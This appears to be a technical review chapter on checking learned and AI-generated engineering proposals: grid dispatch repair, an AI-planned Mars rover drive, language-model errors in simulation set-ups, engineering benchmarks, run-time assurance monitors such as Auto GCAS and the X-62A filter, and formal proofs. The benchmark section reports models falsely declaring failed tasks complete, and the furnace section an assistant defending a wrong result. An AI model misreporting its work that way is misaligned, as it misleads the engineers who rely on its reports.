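
In a made-up grid, a northern station charges $20 per MWh and a southern one charges $30. All the demand, 300 MW, is in the south, and the line from the north can carry 180 MW. The neural network predicts 190 MW from the north and 105 MW from the south, which is 5 MW short of demand and overloads the line by 10 MW. The repair software first keeps the northern figure and subtracts it from demand to get 110 MW for the south, as in the alternative to a projection layer described earlier. It then cuts the north to the line's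 limit of 180 MW and raises the south to 120 MW. Supply now equals demand, and the cost is $7,200 an hour, the lowest possible within the line's limit.

The repair does not always find the cheapest dispatch. Had the network predicted 150 and 145 MW, the software would have raised the south to 150 MW and stopped, because that dispatch breaks no rule. It costs $7,500 an hour, 4% more than necessary. To avoid the extra cost, the operator would have to run an optimiser starting from the network's prediction, as Astrobee does with its trajectories.

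On a real alternating-current grid, the power flows obey nonlinear equations, so the repair has to iterate and can fail. The repair also depends on an up-to-date grid model. If hot weather has reduced the line's safe load to 160 MW but the software still uses 180 MW, the repaired dispatch overloads the line by 20 MW.

### Planning a drive on Mars

A trajectory or a dispatch is a short list of numbers, and each limit on it has a precise test. Language models propose routes, computer programs and simulation set-ups, which are less strictly defined and tend to have less complete tests.

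NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m two days later along routes planned by Claude, a language model. The main public accounts are *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, and *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, from Anthropic, the company that developed Claude. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, too long for anyone to steer the rover by remote control. Human drivers normally study the terrain and send the rover a list of *waypoints*, usually no more than 100 m apart.

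For these two drives, the model received images from a camera in Mars orbit and slope data from an elevation map. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and similar features, and laid out a continuous path. Anthropic adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers then ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.

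The drivers also reviewed the plans. According to Anthropic, they made only minor changes, one of them in a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Ground-level photographs, which the model had not received, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely. JPL says the route was planned "without the input of human route planners" and that the model used the same data human planners use. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's more detailed account of this edit.

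JPL says the simulation was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the way. Such a simulation can reveal an invalid command or a path across a slope that the map shows is too steep, but not a hazard missing from the map. The 500,000 variables are telemetry, or data the rover sends about itself, so adding more of them would not have shown the sand ripples more clearly. Sand is a serious hazard, and NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in it in 2009 and never got free.

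Perseverance can also steer around obstacles between waypoints with its own navigation software, so the success of the two drives is not due to the plan alone. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate such planning could halve the time they spend on routes. Neither account compares the model's routes with routes human drivers planned for the same terrain.

### Units, dimensions and combinations of values

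Software can detect some errors in a proposal before any simulation starts by checking dimensions. The *dimension* of a quantity is its make-up in terms of length, time, mass and so on, and both sides of a physical equation must have the same one. The margin for the descending aircraft, v²/(2a), passes this test because (m/s)² divided by m/s² leaves metres. If a language model left out the square and wrote v/(2a), the result would be in seconds, and software could reject it without any information about aircraft. The test cannot detect a wrong numerical factor. The formula v²/a also gives a result in metres, but the result is 255 m instead of 127 m.

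A *unit* error changes a quantity's size but not its dimension. If a program reads a 127 m margin as 127 ft, the margin shrinks to 39 m. Software can prevent this only if every number is stored with its unit. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a case in which a language model entered carbon's molar mass as 12 kg/mol instead of 12 g/mol, a thousand times too large. A dimension check accepts either value, but a range check would have rejected 12 kg/mol, since no chemical element has a molar mass above about 0.3 kg/mol.

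Other mistakes concern the kind of quantity. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in which a language model set a load as a pressure when the task called for a force. Suppose the task was to apply 1,000 N to a panel of 0.01 m², and the model entered 1,000 Pa. The total force would be 10 N, a hundredth of the intended load, and the panel would seem far stronger than it is. Structural software accepts both kinds of load, so the check has to compare the entry with a written requirement that states the load's dimension (force or pressure) as well as its value. In another failure, a drawing lost its scale when one program imported it from another.

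Such errors are common in automated set-ups. *SwarmFoam* (2026) describes a group of language models that configure flow simulations. Configuration-file errors were the largest class of error, at 71% for requests with text and images and 45% for text-only requests. This class includes missing settings as well as mismatched dimensions.

Values that are each acceptable can also be impossible in combination. Suppose a request specifies flight at Mach 2 and 400 m/s but leaves the altitude open. Sound would have to travel at 200 m/s, which requires air at about −173 °C, and no aircraft flies in air that cold. A *constraint solver* can detect such conflicts. An engineer gives it the rules as formulas, and it either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes how their company, MSBAI, uses one in its engineering system.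 The system stores each value with its type, unit, permitted range and origin, and an action must satisfy a set of written rules before it reaches a simulator or a machine.

### Simulation in the loop

A language model can write the input files for a simulation, run the simulator, read the error log, edit the files and try again. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) measured how much these repairs help on FoamBench, a collection of 110 flow problems for the open-source simulator OpenFOAM, using Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose coding tool.

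Most cases need at least two runs, one to build the mesh of small cells that the simulator works on and one to compute the flow. The model solved 79 of the 110 cases with a limit of two runs, 85 with three, 99 with five and 106 with ten. It solved 89 without worked examples for the simulator, and 106 when told to read the relevant example first. Telling the model to reflect on its files before running them made no difference, but it was already solving 106 cases, so reflection could have helped in only four.

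FoamBench counts a case as solved only if the computed flow is close to a reference solution. Four of the other benchmarks in the same study count a case as solved if the simulation converges, meaning that its successive approximations settle. The best models reached 100% on all four, which is weaker evidence than 106 of 110 on FoamBench. On FEABench, which has 15 harder problems that couple several kinds of physics, the best model solved 5.

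In ordinary engineering work, there is no reference solution to check the result against, so the loop tends to end as soon as the simulator stops reporting errors. *SimulCost* (2026), a benchmark that also counts the cost of each run, lists this as a typical failure, with some models treating convergence as the only criterion of success and ignoring other diagnostics. Repeated attempts make this worse, because the models keep changing the set-up until it converges, whether or not the changes bring it closer to the real problem.

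### Scores on engineering work

EngiWorld tests a wider range of tasks, with 1,301 in 26 professional programs for mechanical design, simulation, manufacturing, buildings, electronics and 3D graphics. Software reopens the files a model has produced and checks, for example, that the dimensions are correct and the results are physically feasible. For most tasks, one failed criterion means a score of zero. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on a sample of 306 tasks, and two were clearly ahead.

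| Type of task in Gao and colleagues | Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in one named program | 175 | 50.3 | 44.6 |
| Choose a suitable program | 28 | 25.0 | 17.9 |
| Build a model from drawings | 36 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Improve a design within limits | 33 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| Carry a design through several programs | 24 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Solve a problem with free choice of software | 10 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
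| All tasks, out of 100 | 306 | 44.7 | 38.6 |

Across all seven models, only 6 of 168 attempts to carry a design through several programs succeeded. Four of these tasks also have a version that asks for the same final design but lets the model choose the software and the order of steps. The models succeeded in 13 of 28 attempts at this open version and in none of the 28 at the original. They could sometimes do the engineering, so the main difficulty seems to be handing files from one program to the next. That matters for aerospace, where a wing design passes through separate tools for shape, airflow and strength.

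When the stronger models failed, they usually declared the task complete anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 87% of its failures and Claude Opus 5 in 74%. In one run the model cut a channel into the wrong face of a part, and in another it assigned a mounting hole the wrong role, yet it claimed in its final report that every requirement was met. A weaker model that runs out of time is less dangerous in this respect, because the engineer can see that it has not finished.

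*MechFoundry* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than those in the table. Agents based on it set up and ran analyses on 50 objects, including furniture, buildings and vehicle parts. This demonstrates breadth but gives no score comparable with EngiWorld's, so the figures in the table may understate what the latest models can do.

### A converged answer to the wrong problem

Chiang and He describe how a simulation can run perfectly and still be wrong. A researcher with no background in fluid mechanics used the language models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate a furnace in which methane forms graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, on copper foil. Gas enters a tube at 300 K, heats to 1,273 K and flows over the foil. At one stage GPT set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 m/s instead of the correct 3.45 m/s, and nobody noticed the error until thirteen prompts later.

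The correct speed is 3.45 m/s. The flow meters let in 100.5 cm³ of gas per minute, or 1.675 cm³ per second, measured at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. The pressure in the furnace is about 950 times lower and the absolute temperature at the inlet is about 10% higher, so the gas takes up roughly 1,044 times as much space, or 1,749 cm³ per second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives 345 cm/s.

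Multiplying this speed by 1,273/300 gives 14.6 m/s, which is the wrong value. The gas would reach that speed at the furnace temperature, so the error probably came from using that temperature at the inlet.

No solver could have detected the mistake, because a furnace with an inlet speed of 14.6 m/s is a valid physical problem, and the simulator solved it. The speed has the right dimensions and is plausible for a gas in a tube. Mass is also conserved, because the excess gas that enters at one end leaves at the other. The only sign of the error is that the simulated furnace uses 4.2 times as much gas as the flow meters supply, and someone has to compare the two because the flow meter figure comes from outside the simulation.

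The same project also produced an error in the equations themselves. Both models wrote the methane transport equation without the gas density, which is valid only if the density is constant. Here the gas expands about fourfold as it heats, so it speeds up. Without density, the equation balances the higher speed by lowering the share of methane, which fell to about 27% of its inlet value. This looked just like the reaction on the foil using up methane. The engineer can expose the error by switching the reaction off, since nothing then consumes methane and its share should stay constant along the tube.

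Asking the assistant about a suspicious result was not a reliable check. In a later stage, the simulated graphene covered the foil about 200 times too fast. The assistant defended this result through three versions of the model, citing the relative speeds of reaction and flow, and did not find the faulty equations. Chiang and He recommend building a simulation in stages and setting a numerical test for each stage beforehand, such as a hand calculation or a balance of what enters and leaves. Giving the AI models explicit rules from the literature greatly reduced the number of prompts in the final stage, but errors of both kinds still occurred. This was a single project with one inexperienced user, so it cannot show how often such errors occur.

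### Who has the final say

A team that uses these methods has to decide what can reject a proposal. The weakest arrangement leaves that decision to the model that made the proposal. Adding a second language model as a reviewer helps less than it seems to, because both models may make the same mistake. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, especially among the more accurate ones.

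Grosvenor and colleagues argue that learned components should only propose and rank, written rules should be able to block any proposal, and decisions should rest on validated physics. They tested this in a workflow that generates aircraft shapes from images, builds a mesh around each and computes the airflow with the open-source solver SU2. The developer reported all the results. In an earlier version of the workflow, 0.75% of cases converged. A new mesh generator raised this to 39%, even with randomly chosen settings. When learned predictors chose the settings, 74 of 100 cases with previously unseen shapes converged at the first attempt.

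Conventional software thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The improvement was also measured by convergence, which does not show that a set-up is correct, since the furnace simulation converged with the wrong inlet speed. Grosvenor and colleagues did not record how many different aircraft the 100 cases covered, so a few easy shapes could account for much of the total. The solver was useful for checking whether a set-up would run at all. One learned predictor gave a set-up a 90% chance of success, but the simulation diverged.

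They also report an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one component to see how much it contributes. They measured the share of an aircraft's surface where the mesh is fine enough to capture the thin layer of slowed air next to the skin. On 312 aircraft surfaces, the full system achieved 98%. Without the written rules, the share fell to 85%. Removing either of two learned components lowered it more, by 23 and 18 points. The experiment used an older mesh generator, and the company has not repeated it with the present one. The results suggest that the rules improve meshes, but the experiment did not test whether they prevent wrong or unsafe results.

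Physics cannot settle every acceptance criterion either, because some depend on evidence or judgement. Tan therefore specifies who or what makes the final decision on each piece of work. He divided the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of a wing, into 17 units and fixed the criteria and tools before starting. A language model wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry. The program had to pass 23 automatic checks, and it did so at the first attempt. Established software computed the stresses without any AI.

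The computed stresses were favourable, but Tan's procedure did not pass them. Its rules, fixed in advance, also required evidence that the results had stopped changing as the mesh became finer. That evidence was insufficient, so the procedure referred the decision to an engineer. A loop that stops at the first acceptable number would have counted the same simulation as a success. Suppose the limit is 250 MPa and three successively finer meshes give 180, 200 and 230 MPa. Each figure is acceptable, but the stress is still rising, and the next mesh might give a figure above the limit.

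The 23 geometry checks are also limited by their written specification. A checker is *sound* if it never passes something that breaks its specification, but Tan notes that the specification of a sound checker can still be incomplete. If the specification omits a hole for a fuel pipe, a spar without the hole passes every check.

Human approval is not a complete remedy, because research reviewed by Tan finds that both experts and novices rely too heavily on automated advice. An engineer who reads only the model's explanation of the furnace would see a fluent argument for the wrong result. The engineer could instead calculate the inlet speed from the flow meters, which takes a few minutes and does not depend on the model.

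## Run-time systems that override unsafe commands

A learned controller in flight issues a new command every second or faster, too fast for an engineer to check, so software has to do it. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the commands of an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, conventional software that is too complex to verify, or a human pilot. Any guarantee comes from the monitor and the backup controller, so it holds however badly the untrusted controller behaves, and engineers can retrain a network without proving the guarantee again.

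### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998, according to *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a paper on an aviation standard for run-time assurance. It consists of the untrusted controller, a monitor, a backup controller and decision logic, which chooses whose command reaches the plant. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version that repeats four steps in every control cycle:

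1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses the physics model to predict the next state if the plant receives that command.
3. Starting from the predicted state, the monitor simulates what the backup controller would do.
4. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends where the backup controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely, the decision logic passes the proposed command. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

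Suppose the descending aircraft is at 200 m, sinking at 50 m/s, and its learned controller keeps proposing to hold that sink rate. The decision logic runs once a second, and a full pull-up needs 127 m. The monitor predicts a height of 150 m after the next second, which is enough, so the command passes. One second later it predicts 100 m, which is too low, so the decision logic rejects the command, and the backup controller pulls up from 150 m and levels off at 23 m. A monitor that checked only the current height would have let the descent continue at 150 m, and a second later the aircraft would have been too low to pull up.

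The decision logic also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, the learned controller may immediately resume the descent, and the command then switches back and forth. This switching, called *chatter*, can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. A *latched* system avoids chatter by leaving the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the vehicle reaching a particular position or a person handing control back.

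### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects fighter pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to such crashes, which can happen when pilots become disoriented or lose consciousness in a hard turn. Auto GCAS treats the pilot as the untrusted controller. It continually predicts the path that an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a stored terrain map, plus a buffer. When the path meets the buffered terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft will clear the ground.

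Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

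By autumn 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. AFRL credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and says the F-35 received it in 2019. AFRL also estimates that it can prevent 98% of this type of accident.

### Unwanted activations

A system that pulls up too early can interrupt a landing or spoil a low-level mission. The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to its acceptance. The system must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. It must also stay inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, because false attitude data could make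 it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. These exceptions prevent the system from causing harm, but they leave the pilot without its protection in those situations.

In 1995, researchers tested how late a recovery could start by having pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that an activation does not count as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

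The descending aircraft loses 75 m in 1.5 seconds. The pull-up must therefore begin above 127 m to avoid a crash and below 202 m to avoid being a nuisance. The cautious margin of 226 m, which allowed for a weak pull-up, a late reaction and an altimeter error, is too high. A designer who wants both protection and acceptance has to reduce these uncertainties instead of adding a margin for each.

Auto GCAS lets pilots select a smaller buffer for low flying, which reduces protection, or turn the system off altogether. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, so false alarms reduce safety as well as convenience.

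### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch replaces the whole command even when a small change would be enough. A *safety filter* can instead alter the command gradually as the limit approaches. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, written h, which is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter permits only commands that satisfy the *barrier condition*

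dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. With α = 0.2 per second, h may fall at up to 20 m/s when it is 100 m and at up to 2 m/s when it is 10 m. At zero it may not fall at all. If h starts at h₀, the condition keeps it at or above h₀e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

For the descending aircraft, h can be the spare height. If z now stands for the height, v for the sink rate and a for the maximum net upward acceleration, then

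h = z − v²/(2a).

Suppose the controller commands a net upward acceleration u. The height falls at the rate v, and the sink rate falls at the rate u, so h changes at the rate −v + vu/a. Substituting this into the barrier condition gives

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

At 50 m/s and with α = 0.2, the filter does not alter a steady descent while there are at least 250 m to spare. With 100 m to spare it requires an upward acceleration of 5.9 m/s², and with none it requires the full 9.81 m/s². The engineer can choose a larger α to make the filter intervene later, but the intervention is then much more abrupt. With α = 1, it would not begin until there were 50 m to spare.

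Where several commands are possible, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's by solving a *quadratic program*:

minimise ‖u − u_desired‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh, with u within the actuators' limits.

This problem is quick to solve because the objective is quadratic and, for most vehicle models, the barrier condition is linear in u. A projection layer solves the same kind of problem, and in both cases the answer depends on the units. An aircraft filter that can change both the roll rate and the pull-up needs weights to compare degrees per second with g, and those weights determine whether the aircraft turns away or climbs.

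The condition has to restrict u, the command that the filter can change. If the engineer used the height z alone as the barrier function h, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain u. The filter could then detect that the aircraft was descending too fast, but it could not use the condition to determine which acceleration to command. Including the sink rate v in h solves this problem.

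### Limited control power

A filter of this kind fails if no command within the actuators' limits satisfies the barrier condition. Suppose an engineer chose the plausible rule that the aircraft must always be at least two seconds from the ground at its current sink rate, so that h = z − 2v. The rate of change of h is then −v + 2u. At a height of 100 m and a sink rate of 50 m/s, h is zero and the condition requires u to be at least 25 m/s². This is over two and a half times what the aircraft can achieve, so the quadratic program has no solution. The problem never appears at sink rates below 19.6 m/s, so gentle test flights would not reveal it.

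A barrier function is therefore valid only if every state in the safe set has at least one permitted command that satisfies the condition. The spare height passes this test because a full pull-up keeps it constant. Engineers can find such a function by hand for an aircraft with two state variables, but real aircraft have many more. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the largest safe set comes from a partial differential equation that becomes impractical to solve as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and 10¹⁶ for eight.

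Simulating a backup manoeuvre avoids this calculation. The engineer starts with a small *backup set* of states that are known to be safe, such as level flight well above the ground or a circle in clear airspace. From the present state x, software then simulates the backup manoeuvre for T seconds. If x_b(t) is the simulated state after t seconds, the safety value is

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_b(T)), min h(x_b(t)) for t from 0 to T }.

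Here h measures the distance from the limit, and h_b is zero or positive inside the backup set. The formula sets h_I to the smaller of the lowest h along the path and h_b at its end. If h_I is at least zero, the vehicle can fly the whole manoeuvre without breaking a limit and end in the backup set, where the backup controller can keep it. Every state along the way is also safe, because the vehicle can complete the manoeuvre from there.

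For the descending aircraft at 227 m, the simulated pull-up reaches its lowest point at 100 m, so h_I is 100 m. A pull-up started at 100 m would reach −27 m, so that state is unsafe. These results agree with the formula v²/(2a), but the simulation can also include the time needed to roll level, uneven terrain and other details that have no simple formula. Auto GCAS relies on the same principle.

A safe set depends on the controller, so an aircraft that could escape by turning may count as unsafe if the software simulates only a pull-up. The simulation also becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, and the software checks it only at intervals. At 100 m/s, an aircraft travels 50 m between checks half a second apart, so the checks could miss a mast. Engineers can check more often or use a larger margin, and they also need a margin for differences between the model and the vehicle.

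Hobbs and colleagues point out that even an unverified controller, such as a neural network, can propose the backup manoeuvre, provided that trusted software simulates each proposal and stores the last one that passed. If a new proposal fails, the vehicle flies the stored manoeuvre. The guarantee then depends on the simulation and storage, much as a trajectory solver's guarantee depends on its final check.

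### The filter on the X-62A

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a filter with a simulated backup on the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane. Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops such filters.

A quadratic program would have required them to calculate how a small change in each state variable alters the entire simulated manoeuvre. With eight variables, that means solving 64 additional equations alongside the simulation. They used a simpler *blending rule* instead:

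u = (1 − λ)u_desired + λu_backup, where λ = exp(−βh).

Here h is the safety value from the simulated manoeuvre, with negative values treated as zero. The constant β sets how quickly control passes from the pilot to the backup controller as the aircraft approaches the limit. If β were 0.01 per metre, λ would be 0.05 at 300 m, 0.37 at 100 m and 1 at the limit. At 100 m, the aircraft would receive 63% of the pilot's command and 37% of the backup's. At the limit, the backup controller has full control, and according to the model its manoeuvre keeps the aircraft inside the safe set.

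Unlike the quadratic program, this rule does not compute the nearest safe command, so it can change a harmless command if the aircraft is close to a limit. λ drops again as the aircraft moves away. The advantage of the rule is that the computer does not have to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle.

The filter's model has eight state variables, which are three angles of orientation, three coordinates of position, the roll rate and the load factor. The *load factor* is the force that the pilot feels, in multiples of normal weight. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always flies where its nose is pointing. It ignores wind and does not predict changes in airspeed. The filter controls the commanded roll rate and the commanded load factor.

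The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn to whichever side is quicker. This avoids both a forbidden area ahead and an altitude limit above or below. At bank angle φ and speed V, the turn radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s and 60 degrees that is about 2.4 km, so the filter has to act well before the aircraft reaches the boundary.

The filter handled load factor differently. In the model, the measured load factor N follows the commanded one u_z with a simple lag,

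dN/dt = (u_z − N)/τ,

where τ is a time constant. If N is at its limit of 4 g and the command is no higher than 4 g, N cannot increase further. Clamping the command to between 0.2 and 4 g should therefore keep the load factor itself within those limits, with no need to simulate a manoeuvre.

### Fourteen attacks on the limits

A human pilot, not an AI, flew all fourteen test points over five flights and tried to break the limits. The table summarises the types of test.

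| Limits in Singletary and colleagues | What the pilot did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor, 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within range, but the measured load factor slightly overshot |
| Altitude, 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both limits held, with mild bouncing |
| Geofence, a virtual boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Held, and the aircraft flew along the boundary |
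| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once, with the nose about 5 degrees down | Both held, with a bank of about 60 degrees |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load factor | Attacked repeatedly, once for ten minutes | Geofence and floor held, but the load factor slightly overshot |

In one of the combined tests, the filter gradually banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the geofence, while the pilot tried to roll the other way. A level turn at that angle requires 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. When the pilot turned away from the boundary, the filter returned control. He then flew at the boundary again with the nose down, reaching it and the altitude floor at nearly the same time. This time he pulled up hard himself, and the filter allowed the maneuver but capped the command at 4 g.

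The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g, even though the command never did. The proof that clamping is enough was correct for the model, which treats the actuators as a simple lag, but not for the aircraft. Real actuators have more complicated dynamics, so the aircraft's response can overshoot. For example, a system with a damping ratio of 0.5, which oscillates a little before settling, overshoots a sudden change by 16%, or about 0.5 g on a change from 1 to 4 g.

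Singletary and colleagues say that the filter satisfied the safety constraints at all fourteen test points, but their measurements show load factor exceeding its limit. The overshoots were small, and load factor stayed far below what the pilot had requested, but a limit set at the point of structural damage would have left no margin for them. The researchers suggest clamping the command slightly below the true limit, or using a better actuator model and treating load factor like the other limits.

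The model also omits airspeed, which may matter. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the filter had no limit to prevent this. The researchers propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air. Without them, the filter could in principle enforce all its existing limits while the aircraft becomes too slow to fly the backup turn.

Near the altitude floor, the filter began to act relatively far from the limit, restricting the pilot more than necessary. The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. As it descended, λ rose and gave the backup manoeuvre more control, which pushed the aircraft up. The climb then lowered λ, giving the pilot enough control to push the aircraft down again. A steeper blending function or a stronger backup manoeuvre would reduce the bouncing by taking more control away from the pilot. The researchers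 rejected both because they wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limit. That reason would matter less if a neural network replaced the pilot, but the network might also push against the limits in ways that no test pilot tried.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The standards organisation ASTM International has published rules for building such systems in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard was written with drones in mind but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. If a function is too complex or opaque to certify with the usual development evidence, the standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative. Nagarajan and colleagues describe what the draft of this edition required of each part of a run-time assurance system.

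| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Untrusted function | May lack the usual evidence, but may operate only where the other parts can protect the aircraft |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data for validity and consistency, so that the trusted parts do not act directly on untrusted data |
| Safety monitor | Continuously looks for misbehaviour and selects one source of commands without ambiguity |
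| Switch | Passes on the commands from the selected source |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state, though it may perform less well than the untrusted function |

The trusted parts (the monitor, switch and recovery function) need the assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. If a learned autopilot's failure could be catastrophic, all three must meet level A. The most demanding assurance work moves from the network to these parts but is no less rigorous.

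The draft also requires the developer to have a monitor that can detect the untrusted function's misbehaviour, and a recovery function that can then keep the aircraft safe, for every condition in which the untrusted function may operate. If either is missing, the developer must add it or bar the untrusted function from operating in that condition. For example, a drone whose recovery function cannot cope with strong wind may not use its learned controller in strong wind, even if the controller copes well. The monitor must also act early enough for the recovery to succeed, allowing for computer delays.

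The standard leaves the choice of recovery open. In one of its examples, a trusted recovery function backs up a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot can take over if both fail. In another, a German cargo drone ends its flight if it breaches a geofence, to avoid reaching a populated area. Ending the flight may destroy the drone, but this can count as safe under the standard because the developer and the authority define what the system has to protect.

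### Whether the monitor is simpler

The case for run-time assurance depends on the monitor and backup being easier to verify than the controller they guard. Auto GCAS supports this view because it uses only one manoeuvre and one comparison with the terrain, although a pilot can fly into the ground in many ways. The X-62A's filter simulates eight equations, and a proof about them holds whether a person or software is flying.

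The parts of these systems can become complicated, however. Besides its manoeuvre, Auto GCAS needs a terrain map, failure detection and exceptions for operations such as landing and refuelling. A filter based on a quadratic program needs a solver that always finishes in time. The monitor for a learned landing system may need its own estimate of the aircraft's position, which is little help if it shares the network's errors.

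Choosing a safe response is harder when an aircraft faces several hazards at once, such as being about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may therefore climb across the geofence. An integrated design can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both hazards, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Engineers can verify each module more easily in the modular design, but the logic that chooses between modules becomes the difficult part.

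Adding a second monitor to check the first would leave the second unchecked, so engineers must eventually verify some component by other means. Simple switching logic and mathematical proofs both help, and software can sometimes generate the monitor directly from a proof. Engineers can also verify the parts separately if the guarantees of one part cover the assumptions of the next. For example, the backup pull-up assumes that it starts with at least 127 m of height, which the monitor must guarantee. The monitor in turn assumes that the altimeter is accurate, which engineers must verify separately.

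Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller can do the job, because the extra parts add cost, can fail and give attackers more targets. They also say that run-time assurance cannot replace all confidence in the main controller, and the Auto GCAS tests show why. The system activated 1,670 times without a failure, which gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.18% per activation, provided that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that were the only evidence for a backup on an airliner, and each failure of the backup were catastrophic. Meeting a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would then require that the learned controller trigger the backup no more than about once in 1.8 million flight hours.

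## Decision rules proved correct against a physical model

A monitor protects an aircraft only if its rule is correct in every state the aircraft can reach, and test flights cover few of those states. If the rule is short enough to write down, engineers can prove it correct for all those states. They describe the aircraft's motion with equations and the rule as a small program, then show that no sequence of permitted decisions breaks the safety limit. As with any run-time monitor, a neural network can then choose any permitted decision.

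### Proving one cycle instead of every flight

An aircraft under software control is a *hybrid system*, because the software decides at separate moments while the aircraft moves continuously in between. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for stating and proving properties of such systems. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for it, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. A typical safety statement has the form

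init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

Here ctrl is the decision rule, plant is the equations of motion, and the star means the two alternate any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies init, every state it can reach satisfies safe.

The descending aircraft's controller decides once a second. It may hold its sink rate v only if h − v ≥ v²/(2a), where h is in metres and v in metres per second. Otherwise it must pull up fully. The condition safe is h ≥ 0, and init is h ≥ v²/(2a).

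Nobody can check endless repetitions one by one, so the proof uses a *loop invariant*, a property that is true at the start and that every cycle preserves. Here the invariant is h ≥ v²/(2a). An aircraft that holds its sink rate for up to a second loses at most v metres, and the test allows this only when the height exceeds v²/(2a) by at least that much. In a full pull-up, the spare height, h − v²/(2a), stays constant. Both choices therefore preserve the invariant, so the aircraft never goes below the ground. The symbols stand for any values, so one proof covers every height, sink rate and pull-up strength.

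### Advice to avoid a mid-air collision

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the FAA's planned successor to TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined a development version in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). That version issues 16 kinds of vertical advisory, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

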